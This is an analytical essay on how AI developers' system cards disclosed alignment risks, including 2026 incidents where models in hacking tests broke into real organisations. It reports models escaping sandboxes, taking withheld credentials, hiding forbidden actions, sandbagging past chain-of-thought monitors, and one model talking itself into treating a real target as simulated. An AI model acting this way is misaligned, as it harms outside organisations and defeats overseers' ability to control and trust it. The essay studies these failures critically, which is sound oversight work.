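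A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also distort a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems.

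Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a related dispute over an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, objected that it is easy to steer a model into behaviour that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, replied that he had thought it important to show people what the risks look like. Both can be right, since a contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible without showing how often it would happen.

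OpenAI's most troubling result came from an experiment in which it told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor reading the chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment gives no reason to think it held back on the biology tests. But the conclusion that Astra is below the Critical level in biology depends on the assumption that it was trying on those tests.

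### What outside testers could check

*Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed evaluation reports and found that most omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. The Astra card describes access better than most. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of the model and could read its chain of thought for two of those days. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the short testing time and the model's high evaluation awareness.

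AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. AISI also ran out of time for tests in which the model works as an agent. It noted that the reasoning summaries available to ordinary users were missing for up to 80% of long simulated hacking runs, which could make it harder for outsiders to monitor the model after release. Both testers added scenarios that OpenAI had not used, but neither could confirm OpenAI's overall judgement or claimed to have done so.

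### Informative or thin?

Reviewers disagree more about whether these sections would reveal a new problem than about whether they are honest. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's, and was not at all confident that its tests would detect new alignment problems or dangerous abilities. He still thought the release was unlikely to pose big new risks, but he based this mostly on the overall picture, including how people were reacting to the model.

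He is more positive about Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief account of Gemini 3 Pro, and agrees with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model to date. He also complains that both companies describe tests but withhold the results. In the later *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supports the release but thinks Anthropic's process for making such decisions is breaking down.

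Samadi puts less weight on length, which he thinks can make a report harder to follow. He prefers reports that let an outsider see how the evidence led to a decision. His examples include the Claude 4 card, where Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and Meta's Muse Spark report, which separates the risk before safeguards from the risk remaining after them.

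### What secrecy can excuse

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. OpenAI did not name the software that Astra broke into, because the flaws may still be unpatched. It also withheld details of its biological attack scenarios, though it showed them to selected outside experts. Reed and colleagues add that published test questions can leak into a later model's training data, and that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

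STREAM already allows for these concerns by accepting redacted questions and independent checks, and OpenAI published a redacted question in a 2024 study. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Mythos Preview as a case where such checking is still missing. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

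Secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out the number of attempts, the score that would have caused concern, or how many days outside testers had. None of these would be much use to an attacker or a competitor.

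## Did the reports give warning of the incidents of 2026?

One report gave partial warning. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model occasionally broke through restrictions to finish a task. Over the next six months, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. But those were other models, and the main one in the best-known case was internal, so no release report would have covered it.

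### The four cases

In July, agents escaped the test environment while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, so no system card was due for it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, which included copying private test data into a public dataset. Readers could not have learned about the research model from even a very frank system card for Sol.

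Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called the second model "pre-release", which could have led readers to expect a system card for it later.

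OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, and Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model each breached another. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but does not say when each model's breach took place.

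Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits Mann's outlet, The Information, with the first report, which Meta then confirmed. Meta had published an evaluation report on the model that covered loss of control, weapons and hacking. If the breach happened before Meta finished that evaluation report, it was probably the most relevant finding Meta could have included.

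Google's case took the longest to become public. A Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, and Google confirmed it only in September, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) shared on his blog.

| Model | Public report | Coverage of unauthorised action | Risk level for misalignment or loss of control | Later changes to the report | How the public learned of the breach |
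|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal research model | None due | None | None | None | From Hugging Face, then from OpenAI five days later |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | System card | Tests of covert abilities, monitoring of training and internal use | "Very low" | None known | From Anthropic on 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | System card, 9 June | Occasional reckless or destructive actions | "Very low" | Corrections in June, before Anthropic knew of the breach | From Anthropic on 30 July |
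| Anthropic, internal research model | None due | None | None | None | From Anthropic on 30 July |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Evaluation report | An assessment of loss of control | "Moderate or lower" for the first Muse Spark | None known | From the press, then from Meta on 5 August |
| Google, Gemini (version unclear) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About four months after the test |

The Gemini row is mostly empty because a reader needs to know the version to find the right model card.

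### What Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened the card's alignment assessment with a passage on "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A more capable model can do more damage when it does something wrong, and people tend to give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

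The severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox and send a researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, a version took an action that it seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use.

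Anthropic had also seen this behaviour in training. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Every time it succeeded, it used its internet access only to complete the task.

This is quite close to what happened in July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find a way to pass a difficult test, and Anthropic found no sign in its own three cases that a model was pursuing a separate goal. The Mythos Preview card also reported that outside testers had found the model could attack a small company's network from start to finish if its security was weak. The targets were similar in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, where its models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems.

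The percentages in the card also sound more reassuring than they should. A rate of 0.01% is one episode in 10,000, so 141,006 runs at that rate would produce about 14 cases. Claude breached a real organisation in six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, so they can't be compared closely, but a company that runs more than 100,000 tests should expect to see behaviour this rare.

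### How clear was the warning?

Anthropic acknowledged the limits of its checks. It withheld the first usable version from most internal use during a 24-hour review, which found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The worst behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gave several reasons for this, including that its automated tests did not imitate very long tasks well. It also wrote that its current methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in much more advanced systems.

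The risk rating gave a milder impression. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the fuller wording, which refers to "significantly harmful outcomes". Whether the later breaches contradict the rating depends on how much harm counts as significant. The worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data, which is serious for the company but far from a catastrophe. Anthropic published no rating of how likely a Claude model was to break into a business.

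People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who complained that Anthropic had trained away "warning signs" and then called the model especially aligned. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the card had made it relatively clear that current methods would not be good enough for superintelligence, though his first drafts had been blunter. Soares said he appreciated the card's bluntness in many places but thought it treated the incidents as rare misbehaviour when they were signs of deep misalignment.

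The card may also have served as publicity, but it gave specialists enough information to ask whether hacking tests were safe to run. Anthropic itself did not apply the lesson widely enough. At least one of its models broke into a real organisation in April, the month the card came out, and Anthropic did not find out until it began its review on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence wasn't hard to find once someone looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

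### Can a report foresee a badly configured test?

Anthropic argues that its breaches were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task.) The models were told to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

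This is a good defence of the system cards on one point, because nobody writing about Opus 4.7 could have predicted that mistake. It explains less well what the models did. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing a harmful software package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but an alignment assessment should try to measure such differences between models.

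Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Its system card reported that the model suspected it was being tested at significant rates. Those figures cast doubt on the good results, and they were also a reason to worry about what the model might do to a real target that it thought was fake.

The defence is much weaker for OpenAI. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that configuration errors had given the Anthropic and Meta models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agent broke out by exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI could not have known about that flaw, but it had other evidence that something was wrong. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised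 message board, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI found further warning signs when it looked back. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and some had earned rewards for cheating in this way. The test itself was also a problem, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's reasoning but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

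A report could have covered much of this without predicting an attack. Developers can say how they isolate a test environment, who watches it, which safeguards they switch off and what happens when a task is impossible. Two days after Meta confirmed its breach, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised similar points in a letter to the company, including how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. Developers that use the same contractor have another reason to share this information. Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so an early public report of the first breach might have led the other companies to check their own tests.

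### Reports that arrive with the release

These breaches happened during tests that developers use to decide what safeguards a model needs. A card published at release can only report accidents in those tests after they happen. The Mythos Preview card also came too late to warn about the model's own early versions, which Anthropic had been using internally for six weeks by then. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them. Outsiders could still use the card as a warning about later models.

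Release reports also tend to describe the product that customers will use. After the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test more than a hundredfold. An accurate report on the product could therefore greatly understate the danger of testing the same model without those protections.

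Updating reports would solve part of the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, lists changes dated three days after publication, so a company can revise a risk document quickly. OpenAI also revised its account of the July attack, and later said that Astra was not involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of reporting if they are dated and made openly, because readers can then see what a company knew and when.

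Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the next model in the series, does include an accident from testing. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach, and rates the incident as low severity. This account is useful to anyone testing a similar model, but it became public only because Anthropic had a new model to document. The research models in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were not released, so no release prompted a report. Disclosures about internal use, such as those Charnock and colleagues propose, could fill some of this gap, but their definition covers models that do a company's sensitive work and might miss one that is only being tested.

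## Does corporate communications pressure keep alignment out of reports?

Since 2020, reporters have documented several cases of AI companies reviewing, softening or delaying their researchers' work. Most of these cases concern bias, economics or commercial secrets. A few involve topics close to alignment, but none shows communications staff removing a passage on misalignment from a report on a new model.

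### How pressure would work, and what evidence it would leave

Communications pressure is the influence of public relations, legal and commercial staff on what a report says. It includes the authors' guesses about what those staff would object to. It can take at least four forms, some much easier to detect than others.

The most obvious form of pressure is direct editing, where someone outside the research team asks the authors to cut or reword a passage. This leaves drafts that differ from the published text, and usually emails. Without the emails, a changed draft is weak evidence of pressure, because authors also cut text to save space or to remove results that turned out to be wrong.

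A company can also require researchers to get approval before they start or publish certain work. Reporters can confirm such rules fairly easily, since the company has to write them down and many employees know about them. Delay leaves a gap between finishing the work and publishing it, though a company may have other reasons for waiting.

Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because if authors expect an objection and never write the passage, there is no draft or email to find. The evidence is mostly testimony from former employees, which a company can also restrict. In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism over exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it dropped the terms.

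Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. They wanted companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. This case does concern catastrophic risk, but the agreements restricted what people could say after leaving, not what employees could write in a system card.

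### Google's "sensitive topics"

The best evidence of direct editing comes from Google. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports, based on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff, that Google had begun asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects. These included face analysis, China, the oil industry, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. The full list had dozens of topics. Reuters named only some of them, and none of those was misalignment or loss of control.

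Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. A draft of one, about recommendation systems like YouTube's, raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they did not have to hide the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google products. The published version instead said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content.

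That paper's title includes the phrase "Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", which makes it the closest of the three to alignment. But the concerns that disappeared were about a product's effects on society, not about a model evading its developer's control.

Another paper described how language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The authors removed a discussion of how this could break copyright or European privacy law, and Google then published the paper with the finding intact. The same kind of edit to a system card would be hard to notice, because the test scores would remain and only the explanation of why they matter would be missing.

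Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google became public the same month. Gebru led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the model card proposal. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI systems that mimic human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

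Google declined to comment on Reuters' findings. Dean had already said that the company was improving its review process and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Gebru's paper came out in 2021 anyway, and the Gopher team at DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, cited it later that year.

### Missing results in the "Sparks" paper

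In March 2023, a reader commenting on an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2023) made a similar claim about the Microsoft team's "Sparks" paper on GPT-4. The reader wrote that a publicly available version of the paper still contained passages that the authors had "commented out", or marked so that they would not appear in print. According to the reader, those passages included preliminary safety tests in which the version of GPT-4 the team studied did worse than GPT-3 on toxicity.

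If the reader was right, the team wrote up an unwelcome result and left it out. But we can't tell from the comment who made the decision or why. The reader also noted that the team had tested an early version, which may not have had all of its safety training. OpenAI had published toxicity scores for GPT-4 that month, so the team may have thought their figures were out of date. The cut results would still have been useful, since readers could have compared the model before and after the later training. But they concerned offensive output, so they are at most indirect evidence about alignment.

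### Stricter review at DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The story's opening, reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), cites seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models.

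DeepMind also blocked some papers that exposed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because it did not want to appear hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. These papers may have been relevant to misuse risk, since attackers can exploit vulnerabilities in widely used models.

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

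DeepMind probably has different motives for the embargo and for its reluctance to publish bad results. An embargo on a new training technique protects a trade secret, and the company would want one even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide. Holding back a comparison that Gemini loses protects the company's reputation, and it could resist publishing a finding that Gemini deceives its users for the same reason. But DeepMind published its 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness in the same year, so the new rules did not keep the subject of misalignment out of print, though a paper with alarming results about Gemini would be a better test of them.

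Strict review may also harm the company. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data, which produced these figures, thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Staff also mentioned low morale, larger offers elsewhere and valuable shares in rival companies, so it is not clear how much the rules contributed.

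### OpenAI's economists and policy researchers

A dispute at OpenAI was about research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, who did economic research there, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had also left.

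WIRED's original report cited four people close to the matter, who claimed that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* points out that the research team's head reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for handling political crises. This reporting line gives communications staff an obvious way to influence the work, but it does not show that they changed any particular paper. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

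Miles Brundage's departure a year earlier is more relevant to alignment. He led the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI disbanded when he left, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage wrote that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles.

Brundage's statement is unusually good evidence because he had first-hand knowledge and spoke under his own name. He described a heavy review process at a company that was already writing system cards. But he was talking about his own policy research and did not claim that anyone had cut findings from a system card.

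### The cases closest to alignment

In one documented case, communications staff approved an outside group's text about loss of control. METR opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR assessed whether further development of such models could lead to an AI takeover, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by producing systems that could survive and spread on their own. It concluded that both were unlikely over the next six months if trends held.

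METR had published a similar evaluation of GPT-5, and Lucas Sato, who works there, later listed what METR had redacted from it:

- details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI.

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review was reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. This is believable, but METR's findings were good news for OpenAI in both cases, so they do not show what OpenAI would have done if METR had wanted to publish an alarming conclusion. The missing reasoning extracts also matter somewhat, because outsiders would need such material to judge for themselves whether the model had tried to mislead its testers.

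The other example is Drake Thomas's remark that his first drafts for Anthropic's Mythos Preview card were blunter than the published text. The person who softened the passage on misalignment may have been a communications officer, a colleague who thought the draft overstated the evidence, or Thomas himself. The published card kept the passage's main point, a warning about much more advanced systems.

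### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers left AI companies in 2026 with public warnings, but the best-known cases were not about edited reports. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He could have meant publication decisions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving.

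Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He complained much more about what the companies were building than about what they had disclosed. If Anthropic had been cutting alignment findings from its system cards, Coxon would have had good reason to mention it, although he may not have worked on the cards.

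### Is alignment bad for business?

People on AI safety forums have made a broader argument that does not depend on any particular edit. They argue that if a company took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, it would have to stop advancing its models and move its staff to safety work. That would destroy a business worth billions of dollars, so the company has a strong incentive not to take the risk seriously.

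People who doubt this explanation usually reply that the heads of the leading laboratories have publicly discussed the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. An employee who wants to raise the subject can therefore cite the statement their chief executive signed.

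Sceptics answer that signing a statement risks little, and that a company will let employees mention extinction but sideline anyone whose concern gets in the way of its goals. The signatures do show that the subject is not taboo. They are much weaker evidence that employees can discuss specific findings, because a report that a particular product deceives its users might put customers off it in a way that a general warning about AI does not.

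The history of capability reports also counts against the idea that public relations determined what they covered. Bias and toxicity took up most of the safety pages in the papers of 2020 to 2022, even though the documented interference at Google mostly concerned bias and other flaws in its products. Google's PaLM paper included an analysis of bias less than two years after the "sensitive topics" rules began. Reviewers may have softened the discussion of bias in those papers, but fear of embarrassment does not explain why the papers measured bias and did not test for misalignment.

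### Is talk of danger a form of marketing?

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate danger to sell their products. The reception of Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic described the model's capabilities in a 244-page card, its first for a model it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The announcement brought the company free publicity. Cal Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to warn New York Times readers about the model.

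Mathew Ingram quotes two versions of the accusation in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping an industry's rules for the company's own benefit. The Bloomberg writer Matt Levine focuses more on investors. He calls the practice "business negging", after the dating tactic of insulting someone to attract them, and jokes that Altman got OpenAI to a valuation of $150 billion by saying nobody should let it build its product.

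Zvi defends Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. He argues that a general release could have given anyone with a credit card a large supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix important software first. Zvi contrasts this concrete danger with the vaguer fears about GPT-2, which he thinks were reasonable in 2019 even though GPT-2 proved harmless.

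Anthropic's warning can be good publicity and also be true. OpenAI's Astra later built a working attack on a widely used browser in less than two days, which supports the claim that such models are dangerous. The attack does not explain why Anthropic gave its warning so much prominence, but readers can check the warning without knowing the motive.

The marketing explanation also fits some parts of the Mythos Preview card better than others. The passage on the model's hacking skill advertises its power. The account of its escape from the sandbox does too, to some extent, because it makes the model look clever. It is much harder to see what Anthropic gained by disclosing that its 24-hour review had missed the model's worst behaviour, since that disclosure makes the company look less competent and gives customers a reason to hesitate.

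Frightening people can also hurt AI companies. Fortune (2026) suggests that executives' predictions of mass job losses may help justify their companies' valuations but have also contributed to a backlash. It cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Warnings about loss of control could easily provoke a similar backlash.

"Communications pressure" explains very little on its own if concern about publicity can lead companies to discuss risk either more or less. A short safety section could be attributed to legal caution and a long one to marketing, so no report would count as evidence against the theory. To be testable, the theory has to predict which topics a company will emphasise and which it will leave out.

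A more specific version of this explanation would predict plenty of material on how powerful a model is, including its power to do harm, and general warnings about the future of AI. It would predict much less on unflattering failures of the product being sold, and that little would appear where few customers look. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models fits this quite well, because the finding about unreported obstacles was in the system card and not at the top of the announcement. But OpenAI did publish the finding, so in this case the pressure affected where alignment material appeared rather than whether it was published.

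### How strong is the direct evidence?

| Case | Form of pressure | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, "sensitive topics" (2020) | Review rules, direct editing | Bias, product flaws, legal risk | Internal documents and named staff |
| Google, Gebru's paper (2020) | Order not to publish | Bias and other social harms | Conflicting public accounts |
| "Sparks" paper (2023) | Unknown, possibly none | Toxicity | A reader's comment about a draft |
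| OpenAI, exit agreements (2024) | Limits on former staff | Any criticism, including about catastrophic risk | The agreements, and OpenAI's decision to drop them |
| OpenAI, Brundage (2024) | Review, possibly self-censorship | AI policy, including AGI | His own public statement |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Review rules, delay | Trade secrets, product weaknesses | Mostly anonymous researchers |
| OpenAI, economic research (2025) | Reluctance to publish | Jobs and the economy | Anonymous sources and a leaked message |
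| OpenAI, METR's evaluations (2025) | Required approval | Loss of control | METR's own disclosure |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card (2026) | Softer wording, cause unknown | Misalignment | A remark by an Anthropic employee |

There is strong evidence that AI companies control their researchers' publications, particularly for Google in 2020, but weak evidence that this control has removed alignment material from capability reports. The last two cases in the table are the most directly about loss of control or misalignment, and in both the main conclusions reached the public.

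This doesn't rule out a larger effect, because self-censorship would leave almost no evidence and former employees may still be bound by confidentiality agreements. A company could make the question easier to answer by following the example of METR's note and stating in each system card which departments had to approve the text and what kinds of changes they asked for.

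## Do the researchers who write the reports lack interest in alignment?

Researchers' lack of interest probably explains part of why papers up to 2022 contain little about alignment, but it explains much less about later reports. The typical AI researcher's estimate of the danger stayed at about 5% from 2016 to 2023, yet by 2023 OpenAI had published a test for power-seeking.

### Four reasons for the same silence

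A researcher who writes nothing about misalignment may never have come across the arguments for worrying about it. Others may know the arguments but think they are wrong, accept them but see no connection to the model they are writing about, or accept them but be afraid of looking odd.

These attitudes call for different remedies. An introductory article can help someone who has not heard the arguments, but it will do little for someone who has already rejected them. A researcher who thinks today's model is too weak to matter might change their mind after seeing a worrying test result. One who is embarrassed to raise the subject may only need a respected colleague to speak first, or a rule that everyone must write the section.

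It is often hard to tell from a report whether its authors were interested in alignment. OpenAI's 2022 risk document for DALL-E 2, an image generator, warned that the model mostly drew men when asked for a builder and women when asked for a flight attendant. People on an AI safety forum complained that readers would think this was among the biggest risks of AI. But an image generator can do very little on its own, so the team could have taken misalignment seriously and still had nothing to say about it for that model.

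### The fear of sounding strange

In 2022, a writer on the same forum argued that the main obstacle was embarrassment. The writer said that plenty of introductions to AI risk existed, but that many machine-learning researchers had still not heard the argument in any detail, and that it spread slowly because researchers who became convinced usually did not tell their colleagues.

The writer gave three reasons for this reticence. Talk of AGI sounds like science fiction, and researchers don't want to seem like cranks. Colleagues may take it as an attack on their field. Most scientists also have no practice in steering a technology's long-term effects or in holding back research because of them. Researchers are tempted both to play up AI's future so that their work sounds important and to play it down so that they sound serious. The writer thought many had settled on evasions, such as discussing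 the future only vaguely or saying that forecasting is not a scientist's job.

The writer gave much less weight to money, because researchers could say far more about AGI without coming close to having to resign, and many could easily find other well-paid work.

A former member of a large technology company's AI laboratory replied that raising larger-scale risks with colleagues was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting, because it was a deep question that could pull them away from their work, and rude, because it implied that a project they cared about might be harmful. They also saw it as low-status because they associated it with an online subculture whose politics they disliked.

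The former employee was more pessimistic than the original writer, and thought that most engineers learn which ethical problems they are responsible for from what their peers reward and punish, so better arguments won't change much. The field had accepted responsibility for fairness and offensive speech and could act quickly on them. In June 2022, for example, prominent researchers signed an open letter condemning GPT-4chan, a model that one developer had trained on a forum full of racist posts and then used to post more than 30,000 messages there.

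This is one person's recollection, and the group was not working on anything close to AGI, so its members could reasonably have thought the subject irrelevant. But the account fits the papers of the period quite well. It would explain why so many of them measured bias and toxicity, and why the Gato paper raised AGI safety but included no safety tests.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, noticed the same reluctance. It wrote in its 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and it kept the statement short to help overcome this. Another participant in the 2022 discussion blamed the reluctance on the "AI winters", periods when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much, and after which talk of human-level AI was bad for a scientist's reputation.

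But embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation. One reader of the 2022 post, who worked in automated trading, had read the arguments and found them weak. He suspected that people on such forums accept them mainly because the discussion attracts those who are already convinced.

### How worried are AI researchers?

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers how likely it was that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, also from AI Impacts, reports a median answer of 5%, the same as in 2016, and adds that another survey had got 2% on a similar question.

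The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

AI Impacts ran the latest round of the survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

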